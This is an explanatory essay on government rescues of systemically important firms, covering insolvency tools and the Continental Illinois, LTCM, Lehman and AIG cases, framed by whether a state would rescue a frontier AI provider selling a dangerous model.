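# Why governments rescue indispensable firms in a crisis, and whether they would rescue a dangerous AI provider

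## What can a government do with a failing firm?

A rescue, or bailout, is support that a government gives or arranges to keep a failing firm, or its business, running. Most failing firms get none. They close, their creditors divide what is left, and competitors pick up the customers. Governments have rescued a small number of firms, mainly banks but also insurers and carmakers, because their sudden collapse would have seriously damaged many others besides their owners. Regulators call such firms systemically important. Smith, who heads the Bank of England's work on failing banks, wrote in *Planning to fail* (2026) that governments felt they had no choice but to bail out large banks in the financial crisis of 2007–08.

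Frontier AI providers, the companies that build the most capable AI models and supply them to others, may come to hold a similar position. A bank typically fails because it has run out of money, but an AI company could be rich and still be selling a model that is too dangerous to leave running. Most of the tools that governments have for failing firms were developed for financial trouble and are easiest to use when a firm is in it.

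### Illiquidity and insolvency

A firm is illiquid when it cannot pay what falls due today. It is insolvent when it owes more than it owns. Take a small bank, with amounts in millions of dollars:

| What the bank owns | | Who has a claim on it | |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash | 10 | Depositors | 75 |
| Loans to customers | 90 | Bondholders | 17 |
| | | Owners (equity) | 8 |
| Total | 100 | Total | 100 |

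A bank's depositors can ask for their money back on any day, while its borrowers repay their loans over years. The bank's equity is what its owners would have left if it collected everything it is owed and paid everyone it owes.

Suppose a rumor spreads and depositors ask for 25 in one morning, but the bank has only 10 in cash. It is illiquid, although it still owns 8 more than it owes. A central bank can solve this by lending it 15, with its loans to customers as security. The depositors get their money, the bank repays the central bank as its own borrowers repay, and nobody loses anything.

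Now suppose there is no rumor, but customers will never repay 12 of the 90. The bank's assets are worth 88 and it owes 92, so it is insolvent by 4, even if its cash would cover months of withdrawals. Lending it 15 does not help, because that raises its assets and its debts by the same amount. The loss has wiped out the owners' 8, and somebody else has to bear the remaining 4.

In a crisis, a shortage of cash can turn into insolvency. If nobody lends our first bank the 15 it needs, it has to sell loans quickly, perhaps for 60 cents on the dollar. It then sells loans worth 25 for 15, loses 10, and ends the day insolvent by 2. The damage also spreads. In the model in the Cleveland Fed's *Central Bank Lending in a Liquidity Crisis* (2016), banks that lose their short-term funding stop lending, the economy shrinks, and other banks' assets lose value, until banks that would be solvent in normal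 times look insolvent.

A bank's accounts may not show whether it is solvent. Whelan's university lectures, *Liquidity and Solvency* (2025), note that an insolvent bank can publish accounts showing positive equity, and that outsiders have trouble judging how many of its borrowers will repay. Regulators also have little time. In the United States, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and deals with failed banks, generally needs up to 90 days to sell a bank that is short of capital, according to its *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook*. It has far less time when a bank runs out of cash.

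### From closing the firm to owning it

The least a government can do is let the firm go into liquidation. An official sells what the firm owns and pays the creditors in order of rank. For a failed US bank, the receiver's costs come first, then secured claims, depositors, general creditors, subordinated creditors (who agreed to wait behind the others) and finally shareholders. Each class must be paid in full before the next gets anything. If the insolvent bank's assets do sell for 88, depositors receive their 75 and bondholders 13 of their 17. If a hurried sale raises only 70, the proceeds can't repay even the depositors in full, and the insurance fund bears part of the loss.

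Court bankruptcy can end in liquidation too, but a judge may instead let the firm reorganize. The firm keeps operating, creditors must temporarily stop collecting their debts, and the parties work out a plan to reduce what it owes. US banks cannot use this procedure. Congress gave them a separate one, partly because a bank's failure can cost the government money (Carpenter and Contino, *Financial Institution Insolvency and the Federal Response to the Regional Bank Failures*, 2023).

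That separate procedure is usually receivership. The FDIC takes over the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers, and courts can rarely stop it. It prefers to sell the business quickly to a healthy bank. If it needs time, it can set up a bridge bank, a temporary bank that runs the business for up to two years, with three possible one-year extensions. When California regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank in March 2023, customers kept their accounts, first at a bridge bank that opened the following Monday and then at First-Citizens Bank, which bought most of the business about two weeks later.

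The FDIC must normally resolve a failed bank by the method that costs its insurance fund least. The Treasury Secretary can waive that rule if following it would seriously harm the economy or financial stability, but only after consulting the President and with the support of two-thirds of the FDIC's board and two-thirds of the Federal Reserve's. Officials used this exception to guarantee every deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, including amounts above the $250,000 insurance limit. So the government can rescue some of a firm's creditors while putting the firm into receivership and not rescuing its owners.

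Resolution is a legal procedure in which an authority takes over a failing firm, keeps its vital functions running and imposes losses on owners and creditors. For the largest banks, the British plan is a bail-in, which covers the losses out of creditors' claims. In the example, the authority cancels the old shares, writes the bonds down from 17 to 13, and turns 8 of the 13 into new shares. The bank now owns 88 and owes 80, and its former bondholders own it. No public money has been used. Creditors have a right to compensation if they end up worse off than they would have in an insolvency. The Bank of England's *Operational guide to bail-in resolution* (2026) also says that the UK has had the power since 2013 but has never used it, and that cases elsewhere are rare. Smith notes that when Credit Suisse was failing in 2023, the Swiss authorities preferred to have UBS buy it.

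A sale like that is an arranged private rescue, in which officials find a buyer or persuade other firms to lend. In 1983 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organized 15 banks to lend to Seafirst, the largest bank in the American Northwest, after its energy loans went bad. Several dropped out, and the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco lent the difference. Washington state law barred out-of-state buyers until the legislature changed it in an emergency session, which let Bank of America buy Seafirst. The Cleveland Fed's *The 1970s Origins of Too Big to Fail* (2017) describes this case and several others from the period, in which private money alone was seldom enough.

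A government can lend to a failing firm or guarantee its debts, but the state then carries the risk. In 1972 the FDIC lent up to $60 million to the Bank of the Commonwealth in Detroit, which had lost money betting that interest rates would fall. The deal cut the par value of the shareholders' stock from $45.5 million to $7.9 million, but the bank stayed open. It never fully recovered, and another bank bought it in 1983. The FDIC now lists this kind of help to an open bank among the methods that the law no longer lets it use.

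A conservator takes control of a troubled firm to preserve it and restore it to health, whereas a receiver sells or liquidates it. Conservatorship is rare for banks. Carpenter and Contino cite a count of only two banks resolved that way between 1934 and 2005. Nationalization goes furthest, since the state becomes the owner or majority owner and can then choose the managers and decide what the firm sells.

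The table shows the usual result of each option, roughly in order of how far the state steps in. Individual deals vary a lot.

| Option | Owners | Managers | Creditors | Legal entity | Services | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidation | Usually lose everything | Leave | Share the proceeds by rank | Ends | Stop | Disappears unless someone buys it |
| Court bankruptcy (reorganization) | Lose most or all | Often stay at first | Accept losses under a plan | Often survives | Continue | Mostly continues |
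| Receivership | Usually lose everything | Senior ones leave | Depositors first, others by rank | Ends | Continue if a buyer or bridge bank takes over | Continues with the new provider |
| Resolution with bail-in | Lose their shares | Authority may replace them | Some take losses and become owners | Survives | Continue | Continues |
| Arranged private rescue | Sell cheaply or keep a smaller stake | Rescuers decide | Usually receive full payment | Survives or merges | Continue | Continues |
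| Public loans or guarantees | Keep a stake, often smaller | Often stay, with conditions | Usually receive full payment | Survives | Continue | Continues |
| Conservatorship | Keep shares, lose control | Conservator decides | Usually still receive payment | Survives | Continue | Continues |
| Nationalization | Lose all or most of the firm | Government decides | Usually receive full payment | Survives | Continue | Continues unless the state changes it |

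### Which firms are indispensable

The most detailed official test of indispensability comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from many countries. Its standard *Global systemically important banks*, in force in this version since January 2021, gives a 20% weight to each of five factors: a bank's size, its connections with other financial firms, its activity across borders, its complexity, and the lack of substitutes for what it does. The test measures how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail.

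For each measure, supervisors divide the bank's figure by the total for a sample of large banks and multiply by 10,000. A bank with 3% of the sample's total exposures scores 300 for size. If it has 1% of the total on every other measure, it scores 100 in each of the other four categories, and its average is 140. The cutoff is 130, so this bank goes on the list and must fund itself with more loss-absorbing capital. The 2026 list has 29 banks, according to Yicai's *2026年全球系统重要性银行名单出炉 我国五大银行分组保持不变* (2026).

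Size matters partly because other banks cannot quickly take over the work of a very large one. But a smaller bank can also be hard to replace if it handles a large share of payments or holds securities for many other institutions. In 2013 the Basel Committee found that the substitutes category was raising the scores of such banks more than intended, so it capped the category at 500 points.

The authorities most want to protect a firm's critical functions, such as payments and access to deposits, which can sometimes continue after the firm closes. For a small bank, moving its accounts to another bank may be enough. The Bank of England's *Who we are and what we do* says the largest or most complex firms "could not go into insolvency".

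### "Too big to fail" and rescue bias

The phrase "too big to fail" became popular in 1984, after a congressional hearing on the rescue of Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank. Representative Stewart McKinney said there, "We have a new kind of bank. It is called too big to fail." The press had occasionally used the phrase before then, and the Cleveland Fed traces the practice to the rescue of the Bank of the Commonwealth in 1972. At the time, the law let the FDIC prop up an open bank only if it was "essential" to its community, a rule that Congress seems to have written for small towns with a single bank. The FDIC found that Commonwealth qualified because of its service to Detroit's Black community, its part in local competition, and the effect a closure would have on public confidence in banks.

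Commonwealth's assets were about 0.1% of US GDP. *Origins of too-big-to-fail policy in the United States* (Nurisso and Prescott, 2020) remarks that officials used fears for the whole financial system to justify bailouts of "surprisingly small banks".

Rescue bias is the tendency of crisis decisions to favor keeping an indispensable firm going over closing it. The term describes a pattern in outcomes, so a single case cannot establish it, and it does not imply that the decision is a mistake. American bank failures from 1970 to 1984 fit this pattern. Buyers took over about 72% of failed commercial banks. Officials mostly reserved simple closure, with a payout to depositors, for the smallest banks. The largest bank they closed this way was Penn Square, with $484 million in assets, and they did so only because fraud and bad bookkeeping had made the cost of any alternative too hard to estimate.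 When a much larger bank failed and no buyer was available, officials kept it open.

Sensible officials might produce much the same pattern, since the failure of a large bank does more harm. *Too Big to Fail Before the Fed* (2016) concludes that rescue is a reasonable response to the danger of runs on large banks that rely on short-term debt. It looks at the period before the United States had a central bank, when private associations of banks, called clearing houses, made emergency loans to their members during panics. The clearing houses had no taxpayer backing, which makes it harder to attribute their rescues to politics.

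The fear of runs was probably justified, but officials probably also applied it to banks that the system could have done without. First Pennsylvania Bank, which the FDIC and a group of banks propped up in 1980, had assets equal to 0.3% of GDP. The Cleveland Fed commentary argues that markets could very likely have handled its failure, and Commonwealth's even more easily. It adds that rescues lead banks to grow too large and take more risk later, because they expect help.

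### When the product is the problem

Under most of the measures in the table, the product continues, as the last column shows. For a bank this is the aim. A deposit account works as well after a bail-in as before, because the problem was in the balance sheet, which new capital or new owners can repair. If a firm is in trouble because its product is dangerous, the same measures don't fix the problem. For example, a bail-in at the maker of a harmful drug would make the creditors its owners, but the company would still sell the drug.

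Governments can already seize some firms for reasons other than debt. US regulators may put a bank into receivership for hiding its books, being in an unsafe condition, or being convicted of money laundering, even if it can pay everyone it owes. Another bank can then take over the customers' accounts without continuing the misconduct. A dangerous AI model, however, would still be dangerous after being sold to a new owner. A conservator or new owner could shut the model down, but customers would then lose the service that made its maker indispensable.

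## Why were Continental Illinois and Long-Term Capital Management kept from collapsing?

Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, lost its funding in May 1984. Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM), a hedge fund (a lightly regulated investment partnership for wealthy clients), nearly ran out of money in September 1998. In both cases officials had only days to act and could not tell how much damage a collapse would do to other firms. The FDIC put its own money into Continental, while LTCM's creditors paid for its rescue.

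### How Continental lost its funding

In the mid-1970s Continental's managers set out to make it one of the country's largest lenders to business. By 1981 it was the largest, and its business loans had grown from about $5 billion to more than $14 billion in five years. Many of these loans went to energy companies. Continental also bought $1 billion of oil and gas loans from Penn Square, an Oklahoma bank that regulators closed in July 1982, and a large part of that lending went bad.

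Regulators saw the danger but did not force a change. The FDIC's *Continental Illinois and "Too Big to Fail"*, a chapter of its history of the 1980s banking crises, recounts that Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker urged Continental's directors in 1982 to change the bank's managers and lending policy. The directors refused, warning that these changes would be the end of the bank and that the regulators would get the blame. William Isaac, then chairman of the FDIC, later said that it "takes real gumption" for a regulator to accept that responsibility at one of the world's biggest banks.

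Continental had few ordinary savers because Illinois law barred it from opening branches. It relied on large short-term deposits from companies and other banks, many of them abroad. Isaac (1984) told Congress in *Federal Assistance to Continental Illinois Corporation and Continental Illinois National Bank* that after Penn Square failed, Continental had to raise about $8 billion every day, a fifth of its funding. Deposit insurance covered only up to $100,000, so these depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble.

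On May 8 and 9, 1984, news agencies reported that foreign banks were charging Continental more for loans and that a Japanese bank might buy it. Depositors in Europe and Japan moved their money out electronically. Foreign bankers withdrew more than $6 billion before May 19, according to an FDIC case study, *Continental Illinois National Bank and Trust Company*. By Friday, May 11, the bank had borrowed $3.6 billion from the Federal Reserve. The Comptroller of the Currency, who supervises national banks, publicly denied the rumors, and over the weekend 16 banks put together a $4.5 billion loan, but the run continued.

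### The guarantee and the FDIC's stake

Isaac told Congress that the FDIC had four options. It could close the bank and pay the insured depositors, who held about $3 billion, but everyone else, with claims of more than $30 billion, would have waited years for the liquidation to finish. It could look for a buyer within days, but no buyer could have examined the loans in that time, and any bidder would have wanted the FDIC to cover the unknown losses. It could give permanent aid, but it did not yet know how much the bank needed. That left temporary aid, which the FDIC chose by "a process of elimination".

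On May 17 the regulators announced $2 billion of temporary capital, $1.5 billion of it from the FDIC and the rest from large banks. The Federal Reserve promised to lend whatever cash Continental needed, and 24 banks offered a credit line of more than $5 billion. The FDIC also promised that no depositor or general creditor would lose anything, however large the claim.

The promise worked only for a while. The staff report in the House Banking Committee's *Continental Illinois National Bank* (1985) describes withdrawals as continuing "virtually unabated". Isaac's figures are slightly more favorable, with Continental's emergency borrowing falling from $9.4 billion to $8.2 billion in the first month, then rising to $12.6 billion by late July as newspapers speculated about the bank's future. Three of the largest US banks sent teams to examine Continental, but nobody offered acceptable terms.

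The permanent plan, announced on July 26, had two financial parts:

- The FDIC took over bad loans that stood on Continental's books at $4.5 billion. It valued them at $3.5 billion and paid by assuming that amount of the bank's debt to the Federal Reserve.
- The sale left Continental with a $1 billion loss, so the FDIC put $1 billion of new capital into its parent company. In return it received preferred shares that would convert into 80% of the company's common stock when the FDIC sold them.

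The old shareholders kept the other 20%, but the FDIC could take that too if the loans did badly enough. They did, and in October 1989 the FDIC bought the shareholders' remaining stake for a total of $403. The FDIC had already replaced the bank's top managers in 1984. It sold its last shares in 1991, and the rescue cost it $1.1 billion, about 3% of Continental's assets.

Continental's depositors, its general creditors and its parent company's bondholders lost nothing. The FDIC had wanted to put its capital directly into the bank, but the bond contracts prevented it. The parent used its FDIC-guaranteed deposits at Continental to pay its debts as they came due.

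Isaac argued that this was not a bailout, because shareholders and top managers fared as they would have in a failure. That is a fair description of those two groups, but large depositors did better than they might have at another bank. By Isaac's count, the FDIC had put uninsured depositors at risk in nearly half of all bank failures in its 50-year history, but never at a large bank.

### Would Continental's failure have spread?

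Almost 2,300 smaller banks had money at Continental, nearly $6 billion in all. The FDIC counted 66 with more than their entire capital there and another 113 with between half and all of it. Irvine Sprague, a former FDIC chairman, recalled that there was no way to project how many of these 179 banks would fail.

The House committee's staff found that the counts overstated the danger. The counts left out deposit insurance, which would have fully covered more than half of the 2,300 banks, and the money creditors would recover from Continental's assets. Suppose a small bank had $5 million in capital and $5 million on deposit at Continental. If the liquidation paid 90 cents on the dollar, the small bank would lose about $500,000, a tenth of its capital. It would fail from this loss alone only if Continental's assets were worth almost nothing.

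Isaac replied that the small banks would probably have lost more than $1 billion, enough to cause a number of failures. A loss of $1 billion on $6 billion is about 17 cents on the dollar. At that rate, a bank with about six times its capital at Continental would have become insolvent, though an already weak bank could have failed with less. The losses alone probably would not have brought down most of the 179.

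Isaac's other argument was stronger. A liquidation would have frozen the deposits for a long time, and a small bank that expected to recover 90 cents on the dollar could have run out of cash while it waited. The FDIC had been testing a remedy at smaller banks called the "modified payoff", in which it immediately advanced uninsured depositors what it expected a liquidation to yield. Isaac said the FDIC could not yet do this at a bank of Continental's size, that it had promised to give notice before using the method widely, and that scores of small banks would still have been badly hurt. The FDIC could not use a bridge bank either, because Congress did not authorize them until 1987.

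Regulators also feared for other large banks, including First Chicago, Manufacturers Hanover and Bank of America. A week after the May guarantee, rumors about funding trouble at Manufacturers Hanover sent its shares down 11% in a day, so investors were still nervous about big banks. Nobody knows whether closing Continental would have set off a run on one of them.

The critics wanted the FDIC to protect only the insured depositors. Isaac had "little doubt" that any other approach would have cost the FDIC more than the rescue, but the later FDIC case study concedes that paying off only the insured depositors might have cost somewhat less. It could have cost much less. The FDIC would have had about $3 billion of claims in the liquidation and shared losses proportionally with the other creditors, so it would have had to lose more than a third of its claim to match the rescue's $1.1 billion cost.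 The financial case for the rescue therefore depended on contagion, the spread of the failure to other firms.

Isaac also argued that Continental was solvent, with $2.2 billion of capital and reserves on its books in May 1984. But the FDIC took over loans with a book value of $4.5 billion and eventually collected about $2 billion on them after expenses and interest. The shortfall of about $2.5 billion was larger than the bank's capital and reserves, so Continental was close to insolvency at best.

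### Long-Term Capital Management's bets

LTCM looked for pairs of similar investments whose prices had drifted apart. It bought the cheap one, borrowed and sold the expensive one, and made money if the gap closed. The gains were small relative to the size of each trade, so the fund borrowed heavily. It earned about 40% after fees in both 1995 and 1996. At the end of 1997 it returned $2.7 billion to its investors without shrinking its positions, so each remaining dollar of equity supported more borrowing.

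The table uses figures from *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), a report by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, a group of the main US financial regulators and the Treasury.

| LTCM's fund in 1998 | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Equity, start of January | 4.8 |
| Equity, end of August | 2.3 |
| Assets, end of August | More than 125 |
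| Futures contracts, end of August | More than 500 |
| Swaps, end of August | More than 750 |
| Options and other privately traded derivatives, end of August | More than 150 |

The derivatives figures are notional amounts, which are used to calculate the contracts' payments, and the fund could not have lost anything close to the full $1.4 trillion. But its borrowing was still dangerous, because with $125 billion of assets and $2.3 billion of equity, it had about $54 of assets for each dollar of equity. A 2% loss on its assets would have wiped it out.

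On August 17 Russia devalued the ruble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors everywhere sold risky assets and bought safe ones, so the price gaps that LTCM had expected to close widened in many markets at once. The fund lost $1.8 billion that month. Its positions were so large that it struggled to sell them, and by September 21 it was at risk of defaulting within two days.

Many derivatives contracts are exempt from the rule that creditors must stop collecting while a firm is in bankruptcy. If LTCM had defaulted, its counterparties, the banks and securities firms it traded with, could have ended their contracts immediately and sold the collateral. They would also have needed to replace the lost trades. More than 75 firms would have been doing this at the same time, in markets with few buyers, and each sale would have pushed prices further against the others. LTCM estimated that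 its 17 largest counterparties would together lose between $3 billion and $5 billion.

McDonough (1998), the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, told Congress that these losses were not reason enough to step in. He worried about investors who had never dealt with LTCM. If prices fell far enough, some credit markets might stop working for days, and ordinary companies would have to pay more to borrow. He added that he might have decided differently without the turmoil of August. Greenspan (1998), the Federal Reserve chairman, thought in *Private-sector refinancing of the large hedge fund, Long-Term Capital Management* that LTCM's troubles might "scarcely have caused a ripple" 18 months earlier.

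### The meeting at the New York Fed

Officials from the New York Fed and the Treasury visited LTCM on Sunday, September 20, and found that its positions were much larger than other firms had imagined. On Tuesday morning the New York Fed brought in Goldman Sachs, Merrill Lynch and J.P. Morgan, and the Swiss bank UBS soon joined them. The four firms first considered taking LTCM's bond and share positions onto their own books, but decided this was not feasible. That left a plan for a larger group of creditors to put new money into the fund.

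On Wednesday morning, shortly before the larger group of creditors was due to meet, McDonough learned that another group of investors, including Warren Buffett, was about to make an offer, so he suspended the talks. The investors gave LTCM until 12:30 p.m. to reply, and the offer lapsed. The creditors resumed their meeting at about 1 p.m. and reached an agreement that evening. Fourteen firms put in about $3.6 billion for 90% of the fund and took control of it, while two others declined.

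Buffett's offer would apparently have left LTCM's partners with nothing, and critics suspected that they let it lapse because they expected better terms from the banks. *Some Lessons on the Rescue of Long-Term Capital Management* (Haubrich, 2007) cites the writer Roger Lowenstein for a different explanation: the offer was for the assets of the management company, which did not own the portfolio, and a lawyer for the bidders withdrew it. McDonough denied encouraging the partners to wait for the banks. But the partners knew that the banks were meeting at the Fed, and that alone may have made it easier to let the deadline pass.

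### Was it a rescue, and was it necessary?

The Federal Reserve did not lend money or provide guarantees, and McDonough said it pressured nobody. Greenspan therefore rejected the word "bailout". Long-Term Capital Management's original owners, who had started the year with $4.8 billion, kept a 10% stake worth about $400 million at the price the banks paid. The creditors left them this much partly because the fund's positions were so complicated that the creditors wanted the existing managers to stay and help unwind them.

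The LTCM deal was still a rescue in the sense used here, because officials arranged the support that kept the fund out of default. Each creditor could gain by seizing collateral before the others, though all would do better if everyone waited. Myron Scholes, an LTCM partner, wrote that some firms were already withholding collateral and that the fund would have gone bankrupt if the Fed had not acted quickly. He called the result "a form of negotiated bankruptcy", which is a good description because the new owners went on to liquidate the fund. Scholes had an interest in defending the deal, but McDonough also told Congress that LTCM would have collapsed without the New York Fed.

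The economist Kevin Dowd argued in 1999 that LTCM would have survived without the Fed, that officials exaggerated the danger, and that their involvement got the fund's owners a better deal. Jim Leach, who chaired the House banking committee, objected that the government had sided with one private group against another group's bid. Greenspan conceded that the arrangement may have reduced the owners' losses, and called this a "byproduct, perhaps unfortunate". He put the chance of serious wider damage "significantly below 50 percent", but still high enough to worry him.

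Later research gives the critics some support. Kho, Lee and Stulz (2000), in a study reviewed by Haubrich, found that the shares of banks exposed to LTCM fell on news of its losses, while those of other banks rose. Investors could apparently tell the two groups apart, which makes a general panic about banks less likely. Furfine (2006) found that banks exposed to LTCM could still borrow overnight from other banks without collateral in early September, so their lenders do not seem to have doubted their solvency. Neither study could observe what would have happened after a default, and both looked mainly at whether banks were safe, while McDonough mainly feared that markets would stop working. The Congressional Research Service's *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue* (1999) notes that economists at the time disagreed even about whether such systemic risk exists.

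The Fed could instead have let LTCM fail and then lent freely to any sound bank that ran short of cash. That would have avoided helping the fund's owners and might have done less to encourage other firms to take risks later. McDonough told his colleagues that he had not wanted to rely on the Fed being "good at damage control". Emergency loans would have helped the banks, but they would not have stopped LTCM's counterparties from all selling at once.

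## Why did Lehman fail in the week AIG was saved?

LTCM was small enough for 14 firms to rescue in a day. Ten years later officials tried the same approach with Lehman Brothers, a New York investment bank with about $600 billion of assets, but the approach failed. The Federal Reserve had helped to rescue Bear Stearns, a smaller investment bank, in March 2008. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on Monday, September 15, and on Tuesday the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurance group AIG. Officials have since said that they could not legally have saved Lehman, but many critics think they could have.

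### Bear Stearns and the expectation of help

Investment banks trade securities and help companies raise money, but they don't hold insured deposits. In 2008 they got much of their cash through repurchase agreements, or repos. In a typical repo, the bank sells a bond today and agrees to buy it back tomorrow for slightly more, which is in effect an overnight loan with the bond as collateral. The lender pays less than the bond is worth and can sell it immediately if the bank goes bankrupt, so bankers assumed that repo lenders had no reason to run.

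Bear's lenders ran anyway. Ball's *The Fed and Lehman Brothers* (2016), a study by an economist at Johns Hopkins University, reports that Bear's reserve of cash and easily sold securities fell from $18 billion on Monday, March 10, to $2 billion on Thursday. Even a lender who trusted the collateral could avoid the trouble of selling it by lending to a different bank the next day.

On Friday the New York Fed lent Bear $12.9 billion through the bank JPMorgan Chase, and took $13.8 billion of Bear's assets as collateral. Bear repaid the loan on Monday with nearly $4 million in interest, according to the Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*. By then JPMorgan had agreed to buy Bear for $2 a share, a price it later raised to $10. The shares had traded at $159 less than a year before. JPMorgan also guaranteed Bear's obligations immediately, which stopped the run.

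JPMorgan did not want about $30 billion of Bear's mortgage assets, so the New York Fed set up a company called Maiden Lane to buy them. The Fed lent it $28.8 billion, and JPMorgan lent $1.15 billion and agreed to take the first losses. Maiden Lane sold its last securities in 2018, and the New York Fed's *Maiden Lane Transactions* puts the public's gain at about $2.5 billion.

The Fed normally lends only to banks that take deposits. For Bear it used Section 13(3) of the Federal Reserve Act, which let it lend to anyone in "unusual and exigent" circumstances. It had last used that power in the 1930s, when its loans totaled about $1.5 million and went to borrowers that included a vegetable farmer and a typewriter maker (Alvarez, Baxter and Hoyt 2018, *The Legal Authorities Framing the Government's Response*). Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, later said he had feared that Bear's default would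 freeze the whole $2.5 trillion market in which investment banks arranged their repos.

That weekend the Fed also opened the Primary Dealer Credit Facility, which offered overnight loans to the remaining investment banks. On March 28 analysts at Citi advised clients to buy Lehman's shares, partly because Lehman could now get more than $200 billion from the Fed. In June William Dudley of the New York Fed wrote to colleagues that without the facility Lehman might have had a "full blown liquidity crisis", according to a chronology by the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2010), which Congress had set up.

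Lehman's chief executive and a senior member of its board told Congress in 2010 that they had not counted on a bailout. Its creditors may have been more hopeful. On September 11 an analyst at Sanford Bernstein told colleagues that no large trading partner wanted Lehman to fail, and that if Lehman lost its funding, the Fed would have to decide what to do. But lenders were already pulling out by then, so they cannot have been sure of a rescue.

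### The Lehman weekend

Lehman had kept buying property after 2006 while some rivals cut back, and by the end of 2007 it had $31 of assets for each dollar of equity. In June 2008 it reported its first quarterly loss, $2.8 billion, and raised $6 billion of new capital. On September 9 the Korea Development Bank ended talks about investing. Lehman's usable reserve fell from $22 billion that day to $1.4 billion on Friday, September 12.

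Lenders had declined to renew about $20 billion of Lehman's repos that week. JPMorgan, which processed those repos and lent Lehman money during the trading day, had demanded another $5 billion of collateral. *Why Lehman Brothers Failed When It Did*, written for Stories.Finance by a member of the team that investigated the failure for the bankruptcy court, argues that such demands for collateral, chiefly JPMorgan's, were the immediate cause of the bankruptcy.

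On Friday evening Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson told the heads of large financial firms, gathered at the New York Fed, that there would be no public money for Lehman. He and Timothy Geithner, the New York Fed's president, asked them to finance the assets a buyer would not want. Of the two possible buyers, Bank of America chose to buy another investment bank, Merrill Lynch, instead. The British bank Barclays reached an outline deal on Saturday to take all of Lehman except $40 billion of property and other hard-to-sell assets, which the Wall Street firms would finance.

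The deal would take weeks to complete, and Lehman's creditors might leave in the meantime, so the New York Fed wanted Barclays to guarantee Lehman's obligations at once, as JPMorgan had done for Bear. British rules required Barclays to hold a shareholder vote first, which would take 30 to 60 days to organize. The Financial Services Authority, Britain's regulator, refused to waive the vote. A waiver would have exposed a British bank to Lehman's losses before its owners had agreed. Paulson called Alistair Darling, the British finance minister, but they did not find a solution, and the deal had collapsed by 11 a.m. on Sunday in New York.

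That afternoon Thomas Baxter, the New York Fed's top lawyer, told Lehman's executives that the company should file for bankruptcy by midnight. Lehman's directors voted to file that evening, and its lawyers did so at 1:45 a.m.

### How the damage spread

Lehman's New York brokerage stayed open after its parent company failed. The Fed lent it about $28 billion on Monday and $20 billion on each of the next two days, until Barclays took over most of its business. The London brokerage got no Fed loans and went straight into administration, a British insolvency procedure. Baxter (2010) told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission in *Too Big to Fail* that the London brokerage's staff went home without pay and that its customers' positions were frozen while prices fell. A hedge fund with shares there could not sell them or borrow against them. The administration was still open in 2016.

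The damage to money market funds was larger. These funds invest savers' cash in short-term debt and try to keep each of their shares worth exactly one dollar. One of them, the Reserve Primary Fund, held $785 million of Lehman's commercial paper, which is short-term company debt without collateral. That was only about 1% of the fund's assets, but on September 16 the fund cut its share price to 97 cents. The Lehman loss alone explains only about one cent of this drop. Much of the rest probably came from savers rushing to withdraw, which left the loss spread over fewer shares.

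Savers had thought money market funds were riskless, but within days they withdrew about $350 billion, roughly 10% of the funds' assets and about 450 times the Lehman holding that had started the run. The funds then bought less commercial paper, which many ordinary companies used to pay wages and suppliers. Bernanke gave General Motors as an example of a company hurt this way by Lehman's failure, in remarks reported by Crane Data, which tracks money market funds. On September 19 the Treasury temporarily guaranteed the one-dollar value of the funds' shares, and in October the Fed began buying commercial paper itself.

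The last two large independent investment banks, Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, also lost funding. Morgan Stanley had a reserve of $55 billion in mid-September, but by September 29 it was borrowing $107 billion from the Fed, so it would probably have run out of cash without these loans. Both firms became bank holding companies, which put them under closer Fed supervision, and raised new capital from private investors.

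One feared loss, on credit default swaps, turned out to be small. These contracts pay out if a company defaults on its debt, and many investors had bought or sold them on Lehman. An auction in October valued Lehman's bonds at less than 9 cents on the dollar, so sellers of the swaps owed about 91 cents for each dollar of cover. But most dealers had bought cover as well as sold it. A dealer that had sold $1 billion of cover and bought $950 million would have owed only about $46 million overall. The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation, which kept the central register of these contracts, counted about $72 billion of them but only $5.2 billion in net payments.

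### AIG's collateral calls

AIG's position was more dangerous because its derivatives unit had mostly sold cover without buying any to match. Its customers were banks that owned collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), securities backed by pools of mortgage bonds and other debt. AIG covered the safest slices, which would lose money only after investors in the riskier slices had lost everything. It had about $80 billion of this cover at the end of June 2008, $58 billion of it on CDOs that contained subprime mortgages, according to ThinkAdvisor's *What Greenberg Might Have Said* (2008). AIG had already lost about $25 billion on these contracts at market prices.

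AIG could run short of cash before any CDO it covered defaulted. Suppose it has covered a CDO with a face value of $100 million, and the CDO's market price falls to $70 million. AIG owes no compensation yet, but the bank that bought the cover now worries that AIG might be unable to pay later, so the contract requires AIG to post collateral as the price falls. If the contract lets AIG post nothing for the first $10 million of the fall while its credit rating is high, AIG posts $20 million. If a rating agency then downgrades AIG, it must post the other $10 million immediately, even if the CDO's price has not moved. On $80 billion of cover, a downgrade like that would require another $8 billion of collateral.

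AIG had problems besides the swaps. Its insurance subsidiaries had lent out securities for cash and invested the cash in mortgage bonds. When the borrowers returned the securities, they wanted their cash back, and AIG could sell the bonds only at a loss. The Congressional Research Service (2009) reports that this program's obligations shrank from over $82 billion to about $3 billion during 2008. AIG also had trouble renewing its commercial paper.

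On Friday, September 12, AIG told the New York Fed that it had five to ten days of cash left. On Monday a group of lenders led by Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan drew up terms for a $75 billion private loan, but they pulled out that evening, partly because of the panic after Lehman's bankruptcy. The next day the Fed offered to lend $85 billion on harsh terms. AIG paid interest 8.5 percentage points above the rate at which banks lent to each other, pledged all its assets, and gave the government a stake of about 80%.

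The first loan was not enough. The table shows the main additions in 2008.

| Date | Support | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|---|
| September 16 | Fed credit line | 85 |
| October 6 | Second Fed credit line | 38 |
| November 10 | Fed loans to buy mortgage securities from AIG's insurers (Maiden Lane II) | 19.5 |
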